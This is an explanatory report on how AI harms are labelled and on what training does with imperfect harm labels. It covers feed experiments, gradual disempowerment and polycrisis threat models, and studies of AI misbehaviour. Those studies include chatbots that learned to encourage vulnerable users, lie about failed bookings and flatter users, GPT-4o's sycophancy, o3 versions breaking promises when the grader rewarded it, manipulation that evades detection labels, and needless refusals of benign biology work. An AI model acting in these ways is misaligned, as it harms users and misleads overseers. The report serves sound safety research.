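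The total is between 2 and 6, so the link is either possible or probable, depending mostly on the answer about other causes. Even if every answerable question received its maximum score, the total would be 8, one point short of definite. On the WHO-UMC scale, a strict assessor could choose at most "possible", because "probable" requires a reasonable response to stopping the drug. While lawyers are still gathering records, the category for cases that need more data may fit better.

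Both scales work less well for chatbots than for drugs. Patients rarely take a drug because they already have its side effect, but a person may turn to a chatbot because they are already suicidal. Every user's suicide would therefore receive the two points for timing, even if the chatbot had no influence on the user or had helped them. Chat records could provide better evidence if the assessor graded suicidal thinking instead of the death. The records might show whether suicidal thoughts eased when the person took a break from the chatbot and returned when the conversations resumed.

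A civil court generally has to decide whether a claim is more likely true than not. A developer would use the same 50% cut-off if missing a harmful reply and flagging a harmless one were equally bad. A developer who considers a miss 20 times worse would act on much weaker evidence, and could train against a reply that a court would not blame for a death. The developer can also label a reply that encourages a suicidal user to act without establishing what caused a particular death, because the label can rest on expected harm.

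## Labelling effects on a whole society

Some harms appear only when many people use an AI system. Each reply may help the person who receives it, even though the replies together leave society worse off. A rater can't see this kind of harm in one reply, or even in one user's whole history, so the label has to apply to a population, such as all the stories written in a year or all the voters in a country.

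### Better stories that are more alike

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, one could ask GPT-4 for a single story idea, and one could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

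Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings by 9.0%. Usefulness covered how well a story suited its readers and whether it could become a published book. Writers who scored low on a creativity test gained the most, and the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

The researchers then converted each story into a list of numbers representing its content and measured how close it was to the average of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea raised similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are small, but the scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points.

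A story's similarity to others depends on what else has been written. The thousandth story about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter may be stale even if it is as well written as the first, which was fresh. A label c(x, y) cannot reflect this difference because it depends only on x and y. The developer would have to write it as c(x, y, D), where D is everything else that people have written with the system. A story labelled harmless in January could then be labelled harmful in June.

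Nobody would call a loss of variety this small a catastrophe. All the ideas came from one model, and writers who used many models might produce more varied stories. But in University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity*, the researchers warn that writers who learn that AI ideas improve their ratings have an incentive to use more of them, which could reduce variety further. Their experiment had only one round, so it did not test this.

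### Good for each user, bad for everyone

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a similar conflict in experiments with college students who used TikTok and Instagram. By the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, the platforms made students better off. The result was negative when the researchers also counted the harm to non-users from other people's use. Many active users would have preferred the platforms not to exist.

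For example, suppose a product has a million users, each of whom gains £1 from it but costs the rest of society £2, spread evenly over a million people. The net loss is £1 million, yet anyone who quits alone gives up £1, and no user costs any other person more than 0.0002 pence. Under a counterfactual definition of harm, the loss counts only if the baseline is a world without the product, rather than one in which a single person quits.

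### Four sources of labels for a population

Developers and governments can look for such effects in four ways, each with its own errors.

| Practice | What receives the label | Likely false negatives | Likely false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social indicators with trigger levels | A country or market | Harms that the statistics do not measure | Unrelated changes, such as a recession |
| Randomised changes | A version of a system | Effects that are too small, slow or widely shared | Chance results among many outcomes |
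| Scoring single outputs | One post or reply | Harm from outputs without the chosen feature | Outputs that have the feature but do no damage |
| Incident reports | One reported event | Harm without a distinct event | Events that look worse than they were |

The Singapore Conference on AI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms* recommends setting warning signs and thresholds in advance for job losses, lawsuits, fake content and the like. A fixed trigger stops officials from getting used to a slow decline. The paper proposes no levels, though, and choosing them is difficult. If a government watches 20 independent indicators and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 64%. Requiring three alarms in the same year cuts the chance of a false trigger to about 8%, but the government must then wait until the harm has spread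 to three areas.

Combining indicators into one index creates a different problem. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

Production is the share of widely consumed works that humans mainly created, and selection is the share of distribution decisions that humans made. Participation measures how much people interact with each other compared with how much they interact with AI, and diversity compares the variety of AI-generated and AI-selected culture with that of human culture. Each jurisdiction chooses its own weights, which add up to 1.

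Suppose production falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while the other three scores rise from 0.6 to 0.8. In a jurisdiction that weights all four equally, the index stays at 0.65. In one that gives production a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, the index falls from 0.68 to 0.56. A trigger at 0.6 would be reached only in the second jurisdiction, although the facts are identical.

Indicators also do not identify a cause. A fall in production might justify an investigation, but a developer could not tell from it which model was responsible.

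*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from two public databases and recorded up to two harms for each. It recorded impersonation or identity theft 108 times, political manipulation or interference 95 times, and job loss, over-reliance and addiction once each.

Those three counts give almost no information about how common the harms are. Both databases, like some laws, define an incident as a single event, so they rarely include harms that build up slowly. For example, in 26 incidents, AI material overwhelmed places meant for human work, such as magazines that closed their submission portals. But a gradual loss of variety in the stories those magazines print would not produce an event to report.

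Sensational cases such as deepfakes may also be over-reported. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. The reports still help identify victims whom user ratings miss, because most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system.

### Feed experiments around the 2020 election

Researchers have far more experimental evidence about social media feeds than about chatbots. Academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on several experiments around the 2020 US presidential election.

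*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that replaced the usual algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, users with the new feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Their political knowledge, positions on issues and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

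In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether people become more extreme because they mostly see posts from their own side. Their three-month experiment included 23,377 Facebook users. Posts from like-minded sources made up 36.2% of what the treated group saw and 53.7% of what the control group saw. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, reducing the number of reshared posts did not change attitudes either.

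### Scoring and re-ranking posts on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that found an effect using labels on single posts. A language model checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and social distrust. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

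The researchers recruited 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. For a week, a browser extension rearranged the treated groups' feeds, moving hostile posts down in one experiment and adding more of them in the other. Everyone then rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
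| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with about three years of change in American society. But both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. The researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment and did not test whether the effects lasted. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no significant difference in the survey afterwards.

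A score for each post is convenient because a ranking system can use it immediately. This experiment also tested whether the scored feature adds up to a change in attitudes, which a developer should not assume. But it tested the eight features together, and an exploratory analysis linked only three of them to colder feelings: hostility towards the other party, opposition to cooperation between parties, and biased evaluation of facts. A post with exactly those three features would score 3 and not receive the label, while a post with four of the others would receive it.

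### What short trials can show

The results from Facebook and X may differ because the experiments targeted different posts. On Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues reduced all posts from like-minded sources, and most of those posts were not about politics. On X, Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile political posts.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative in their views on policies and current events. The views of people who switched the other way did not change. Neither switch affected hostility between the parties.

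The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users continued to follow such accounts after turning it off. Removing a cause after it has had a lasting effect can give the same experimental result as removing something harmless. The null results from Meta's platforms might therefore mean only that the feeds had already had a lasting effect before the experiments began. However, Gauthier and colleagues' participants had chosen their original feeds themselves, so the two groups may have reacted differently for other reasons.

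Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot measure the effects of earlier Facebook use or effects that build up over years. They also found no sign that the results depended on how long people had used Facebook, which is slight evidence against a simple build-up. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more broadly that randomised trials suit outcomes that belong to separate individuals but work poorly for studying complex systems, where people influence each other.

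The Meta experiments are good evidence that changing the feeds for three months in 2020 would not have made individual users much less polarised, but they are weak evidence about how years of those feeds had already affected the country.

### Detecting a shift of 0.02 standard deviations

A change too small to notice in any one person can still matter to a society. If opinions follow a bell curve centred on the midpoint of a scale, a shift of 0.02 standard deviations moves about 0.8% of people across the midpoint. In an electorate of 150 million, that is about 1.2 million people.

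To have an 80% chance of detecting this shift at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs the following number of people in each of two groups:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.02² = 39,200

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the trial's power, which is its 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 500 people in each group, the power to detect a shift of 0.02 standard deviations is only about 6%, barely above the 5% chance of a positive result when there is no effect. Such a trial reliably detects only shifts of about 0.18 standard deviations or more. If a developer thinks before the trial that a shift of 0.02 is as likely as no shift, a null result should lower the probability of a shift from 50% to 49.7%. A small study before release that finds nothing therefore provides almost no evidence about an effect of this size.

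Researchers can use fewer participants if they have good data on them. If people's earlier answers and other characteristics predict three-quarters of the variation in their later answers, 9,800 people in each group are enough. Nyhan and colleagues controlled for such characteristics and had about 11,700 people in each group. They report a minimum detectable effect of 0.019 standard deviations for hostility towards the other party. But across all eight measures, they could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 or more, which is six times the shift in this example.

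### Spillover

Even a huge trial can mismeasure a treatment's effect if the treatment also affects people in the control group, which is called spillover. For instance, a chatbot that makes its users more hostile may also make their friends in the control group more hostile, even if those friends have never used it. The difference between the two groups then understates the harm.

In a simple model, the effect on one person is

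a × (1 if the person uses the system, 0 if not) + b × (share of the population that uses it)

Users and non-users in an ordinary trial live in the same society, so the second term, b, is the same for both groups and the trial measures only a. Releasing the system to everyone has an effect of a + b. For the product that gives each user £1 and costs society £2, a is 1 and b is −2. The trial measures a gain of £1 per person, although releasing the product to everyone causes a loss of £1 per person.

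Researchers can measure a + b by randomising whole regions, so that everyone in some regions has the system and nobody in the others does. This takes many more people, because people in the same region tend to resemble each other and each one adds less information. The required number rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people per region and ρ is the share of the variation in attitudes that lies between regions. With 10,000 people per region and a ρ of just 0.001, the factor is 11. The trial then needs about 431,000 people, or 44 regions, in each group.

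Regions influence each other through travel, trade and national news. Researchers studying effects on a national election or the world economy have no second society to use as a control.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

A label is useful only while somebody can still act on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which humanity slowly loses that ability, a much larger loss than the distorted beliefs and decisions that Anthropic looked for in individual conversations. The argument has six claims:

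1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
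5. Failures spread from one system to another, as when companies use their wealth to shape regulation.
6. If enough systems fail together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to meet their basic needs.

No AI system has to seek power or rebel for this to happen.

One objection to the first claim is that economies and states have often served people terribly. *Gradual Disempowerment* concedes this, but argues that even brutal systems depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs.

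The argument depends mostly on the claim that people will lose influence when AI replaces their work. Earlier machines replaced some tasks and created others, and AI might do the same. But AI may also outperform people at nearly every cognitive task, leaving them no new work to move into. The claim is a forecast, and its prediction about political influence relies largely on an analogy with rentier states, which do not depend on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

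Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of how failures spread in this and similar scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the protests, political movements and conflicts that a decline would provoke. *Gradual Disempowerment* anticipates part of this objection by explaining how a remedy could backfire. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and distributes the money, citizens become dependent on the government and lose leverage over it. This does not show that every remedy would backfire. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but a major social conflict could itself be a disaster.

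People also disagree about whether the end state must be bad. In a milder version of the scenario, humans stay rich and safe but no longer direct the economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this an enormous loss of human potential, but someone who cares mainly about health and comfort might accept this outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that any assessment depends on which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

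### Labels for disempowerment

Some of these claims allow labels that a government could start using now. Most of the indicators below come from *Gradual Disempowerment*.

| Claim | Possible label | When it would come too late |
|---|---|---|
| The economy needs people less | A fall in labour's share of US GDP, which has stayed near 60% for over a century | When workers no longer have any bargaining power |
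| People lose deliberate influence | A rise in the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, or elections that no longer change policy | When nobody can take the decisions back |
| Failures spread between systems | Growing use of AI in lobbying and financial regulation | When the affected companies write the rules meant to restrain them |
| The loss is permanent | Failed attempts to restore human control | Always |

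*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one pathway in which AI displaces workers until many cannot afford to live. Displacement is the easiest step to observe, and it comes before the worst harm. But labour's share of income can also fall for other reasons, and people who lost their jobs might still keep their influence through ownership or politics.

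Ordinary measures of success could be misleading. In the milder version of the scenario, GDP might grow quickly, crime might fall and public services might improve. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control might decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people have handed over authority.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as people having lost effective influence and permanently lost any realistic means of getting it back. A rater could judge the loss of influence from present conditions, but would have to forecast whether it is permanent. Formal authority is a poor guide to either judgment, because parliaments and boards might keep meeting even when their decisions no longer have any real effect.

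A government could run drills to test the second condition while there was still time to retrain people. It might switch off the AI systems in one tax office for a week and see whether the staff could still do the work. A failed drill would show that the office had become dependent on them, but not that society as a whole had lost control.

Nobody yet knows where to set the triggers. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists the location of the tipping points as an open research question, along with how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. An early trigger will often raise a false alarm, so, like a low severity threshold, it suits a drill or an inquiry better than a ban.

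### Interacting harms

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make each other worse. Bales's argument has three premises: AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment; these harms will interact, making the total much worse than the sum of the separate harms; and the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

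Harms may interact because some weaken society's ability to deal with others, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, wealthy people may be too well protected to act, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Suppose cyberattacks and disinformation would each cost a country £10 billion a year on their own, but disinformation slows the response to attacks and raises their cost to £18 billion. Testing each harm in isolation would give a total of £20 billion, but the true total would be £28 billion.

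Bales describes three ways this could end in catastrophe. Power could become concentrated in a very small group, people could hand most decisions to competing AI systems, or a weakened society could fail to stop AI systems from seizing power. Bales calls all three speculative and claims only that they are plausible enough to investigate.

Interactions can also reduce harm. A dramatic accident, for example, might lead to regulation that prevents other harms. Bales mentions this possibility but sets it aside to focus on how things could go badly wrong, so the argument does not show which kind of interaction is more likely.

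Incident counts and unemployment figures can provide labels for the separate harms fairly early. To detect interaction between them, a government would need to compare the damage that similar events do over time. The WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. If a comparable attack in a few years did several times as much damage, after adjusting for inflation, that could be a sign that the health service had become less able to cope. The sign would come too late if the service no longer had the spare capacity to recover. A label for the final catastrophe would always come too late, because the definition requires that humanity's long-term potential has already been destroyed.

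Disinformation could also corrupt the labels. Incident databases depend on public reports, and indicators depend on statistics that people trust. If both deteriorated, reported harm might fall while actual harm rose.

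## What training does to an imperfect harm label

A label that misses harm in one reply out of 200 may be accurate enough to measure how often a chatbot does harm. But it can still fail when used for training, because training reinforces whatever earns the most reward, including harmful behaviour the label misses.

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and a model judge catches 95% of those and never flags a harmless one. The judge misses harm in 0.5% of all replies, so a developer who uses it to measure the rate of harm gets 9.5%, close to the true 10%. Now suppose the developer draws several replies to each question, discards the ones the judge flags, and trains the chatbot on the remaining reply that users like best. If users prefer the harmful replies, perhaps because they are flattering, the chance of training on a harmful reply is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, where n is the number of replies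 drawn.

| Replies drawn per question | Chance of training on a harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but a longer search is more likely to find one of its mistakes. This calculation treats the mistakes as random. If the judge always misses one kind of harm, such as flattery, the chatbot can learn to produce that kind in reply to every question.

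### A penalty that favours subtle manipulation

Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the label flags a conversation. Let r be the extra reward that manipulation earns over an honest reply, d the share of cases the label catches, and P the penalty. The net value of manipulating is r − dP. With a penalty of 1.5, two kinds of manipulation might compare as follows.

| | Blatant | Subtle |
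|---|---|---|
| Extra reward | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Share caught | 90% | 30% |
| Expected penalty | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| Net value | −0.35 | +0.15 |

An honest reply has a net value of 0, so training moves the chatbot from blatant manipulation to subtle manipulation. If the chatbot manipulates users in every conversation both before and after training, the share of conversations the label flags falls from 90% to 30%. To the developer, this looks like a two-thirds drop in manipulation, but the label now misses 70 manipulative conversations in 100, up from 10.

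A larger penalty can help, because manipulation lowers expected reward when P is greater than r ÷ d, which is 1.1 for the blatant kind and 2 for the subtle kind. But an even subtler kind that adds 0.3 to the reward and is caught 5% of the time would need a penalty above 6, and no penalty deters a kind that the label never catches.

Large penalties also make honest replies risky. Suppose the label wrongly flags 2% of honest replies, and a refusal is never flagged but earns 0.1 less than an unflagged honest reply. Once the penalty exceeds 5, false flags lower the average reward for honest replies by more than 0.1, and training favours refusing to answer.

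### Training on simulated users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of this problem. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained it towards the replies with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones. They used four settings, with 128,000 different opening situations in total.

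| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to give in to a temptation, such as drugs or theft | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, avoid the subject or discourage the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
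| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The manipulation arose through random variation in the chatbot's own replies, without anyone having shown it examples, even though the best-rated behaviour often conflicted with its safety training. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

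In the first experiments, all the simulated users gave ratings that the chatbot could exploit. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with two groups. Vulnerable users had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The others had descriptions suggesting independence, and they rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while treating everyone else properly, which earned more reward than treating everyone alike. In another test, it could target vulnerable users even without being told that they were gullible.

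Harm is hard to detect when a chatbot targets only a few users. If it harms only the vulnerable 2%, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of containing no harm. A standard test may include no vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues found that scores on existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, even when every user in training was exploitable. When 2% were exploitable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original.

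The researchers then tried two remedies. One was to mix in standard safety training data, in some cases up to 75% of the total. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the chatbot was safer.

The other remedy was to have a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried asking it a general question about harm, giving it written principles, and having it score harm from 1 to 5 with a strict cut-off. They also tried training against the vetoed conversations instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them, for example by asking whether they wanted to travel in such bad weather.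 In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that passed.

Language models played the users in these experiments. Williams and colleagues argue that at least a minority of real people would give similar ratings, but they acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, because simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and could then rate later replies more highly. A simulated gullible user may also reward encouragement more reliably than a person would, so the experiments can't show how quickly a real chatbot would change. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training became unstable with longer ones. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the vetoes and many of the harm measurements, so manipulation too subtle for it to veto could also have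 been missed in the measurements.

The researchers did not train on real users' ratings, which would have been costly and ethically difficult. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made language models better at misleading the people who judged their answers. Those people were outside evaluators in lower-stakes tasks, so the study is stronger evidence that such training can teach models to mislead people than that it can teach them to target vulnerable users.

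### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months after that paper, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, because the update had made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

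OpenAI trains its models with a weighted mix of reward signals for things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

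Changing how much weight each signal gets can reverse the direction of training, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.2 below an honest one, while users' ratings score it 0.5 higher. If the main signal gets 90% of the weight and the ratings get the rest, the flattering reply scores 0.13 lower overall. If the main signal gets only 60%, the flattering reply scores 0.08 higher.

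Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it based on those results, a decision it later called wrong.

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification for model behaviour already had an entire section against it. But nobody had turned that section into a label for the launch tests. The user trial could not make up for the missing label, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the update had started to reward. In a statement quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too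 much on short-term feedback".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy or the testers' judgment and the user trial looked good.

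The OpenAI case shows that the pressure Williams and colleagues simulated also exists in a real product. It does not show how much of the change came from the thumbs-up signal, because OpenAI described several changes that acted together and did not publish a test with only that signal removed. The launch process also had no sycophancy label for the model to learn to get around. The case is therefore better evidence that user approval can reward harm than that training produces subtler harm.

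### Models that side with their grader

A model can also learn what its grader, the process that scores it, is likely to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow the grader even when they believe that their users or developers want something else. Ordinary behaviour can't show this, because a model that follows the grader acts the same way as one that follows the developer as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

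The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain behaviour and the developer prefers the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

grader gap = (rate of the behaviour if the grader rewards it) − (rate if the grader rewards the opposite)

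They changed the model's beliefs through training because a model that reads about a grader in its instructions may suspect a test.

Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, one saved early in a training run and the other late. In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool.

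| How often the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believed the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Grader gap | 16 points | 78 points |

If the late version of the model keeps its promise, a developer can't tell whether it would still keep it when nobody is grading honesty. Penalising broken promises might not help, because the model could learn only that the grader now checks for honesty in this kind of task. This is a particular problem for diffuse and delayed harms, which graders rarely see.

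The versions came from a capabilities training run that included no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The honesty comparison also covers only two points in the run, and the strength of the trend varied across separate coding tests. The method did pass a check in which Højmark and colleagues applied it to a different model that had been deliberately trained to cheat on tests. That model's grader gap on a coding habit was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

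### Broader labels and needless refusals

A developer could respond to subtle manipulation by broadening the label. In the booking setting, this could mean flagging every reply that discourages a trip. That would catch the behaviour that replaced lying, but it would also flag an honest warning about a hurricane.

Broad rules can have serious downsides, as a study in biology shows. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in groups of three that set the same task for different proteins: an ordinary human protein, one from a serious pathogen, and one that was either a toxin or from the most dangerous organisms. The table shows how often five of the models refused the first and third kinds of prompt.

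| Model | Refused benign prompts | Refused most dangerous kind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 points |

Opus 4.6 already refused every prompt of the most dangerous kind, so the stricter Opus 4.7 could not improve there. Opus 4.7 consistently refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign. Even the prompts about dangerous proteins described legitimate research, so refusing was not always right. On a separate set of 15 clearly harmful requests, all five models refused every time.

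Weidener and colleagues measured the whole system that answers the user, including any filters the company runs around the model. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models matched a few standard templates, which suggests a filter more than refusals the model generated case by case. The figures therefore show what users lose under a broad rule, whether or not the developer used that rule in training.

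A filter is easier to correct than a trained refusal. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Vals AI, an outside tester, reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions (*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*). In August 2026, after several weeks of rewriting the filter's rules, Anthropic cut the number of biology questions passed on by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If Anthropic had instead trained the model to refuse those questions, it would probably have had to retrain the model to make the same change.

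Needless refusals are now rare on most other sensitive topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model refused none of the benign test requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model) and 0.34% with the one used on the company's website. These tests left out the extra filters, which still block some harmless work. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful requests, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5. With the website's system prompt, the rate was 99.5% for both.

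Broader labels can affect a chatbot's manner as well as what it refuses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was markedly less sycophantic than the previous version, but its replies were slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The two changes may be unrelated, but a label that penalises agreement gives a chatbot an incentive to disagree with users who are right.

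### Tactics or results

A developer can also choose whether to label a tactic or its result. In the booking setting, a label for lying catches only one of the three ways the chatbot hid its failure. A label that applies whenever the user did not find out that the booking had failed catches all of them, including any that the developer did not think of. The booking tool's records show what happened, so a rater does not have to rely on the user's impression.

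Most of these harms have no such record, so the developer has to wait for the result or simulate it, as Liang and colleagues did. Labelling by result may also penalise honest advice that turns out badly. Tactic labels avoid these problems, but training can move the chatbot to tactics that are not on the list. Using both kinds of label makes evasion harder, because an unlisted tactic may still produce a result that the result label catches.

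### Limits instead of penalties

A developer can also discard flagged conversations, or limit how many the chatbot may produce, instead of subtracting a penalty. The table uses the earlier example of blatant and subtle manipulation. It assumes that the label never flags an honest reply and that a discarded conversation neither rewards nor penalises the chatbot.

| Rule | Average gain from blatant manipulation | Average gain from subtle manipulation | What training favours |
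|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1.5 | −0.35 | 0.15 | Subtle manipulation in every conversation |
| Penalty of 2.5 | −1.25 | −0.15 | Honest replies |
| Discard flagged conversations | 0.10 | 0.42 | Subtle manipulation in every conversation |
| Flag rate of at most 5% | 0.06 | 0.10 | Subtle manipulation in one conversation in six |

Discarding vetoed conversations never penalizes manipulation. The chatbot still learns from the rest, including any manipulation the label missed, which may help explain why vetoes did not stop the harm in the therapy and politics settings. By this reasoning, training against vetoed conversations should work better, but Williams and colleagues did not find that it consistently did.

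The limit works better than the smaller penalty because the chatbot cannot accept more flags in exchange for more reward. If the limit is 5% and the label catches 30% of subtle manipulation, the chatbot can manipulate subtly in a sixth of its conversations (5 ÷ 30) before it reaches the limit. But a kind of manipulation that the label catches only 5% of the time could appear in every conversation. And if the label wrongly flags 6% of honest replies, even a completely honest chatbot would exceed the limit unless it refused some questions.

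Blocking an action outright is stricter than either, and in the Atari experiments it worked where penalised agents kept failing. Blocking also depends on the label, because a filter can't block manipulation it doesn't detect.

### A label kept for testing

The remaining defence is to keep a second label for testing and never train on it. Suppose this label comes from different raters using a different definition. As training replaces the chatbot's blatant manipulation with subtle manipulation, the share flagged by the training label falls from 90% to 30%, but the share flagged by the second label falls only from 80% to 60%. The developer can see from the smaller fall that much of the improvement is evasion.

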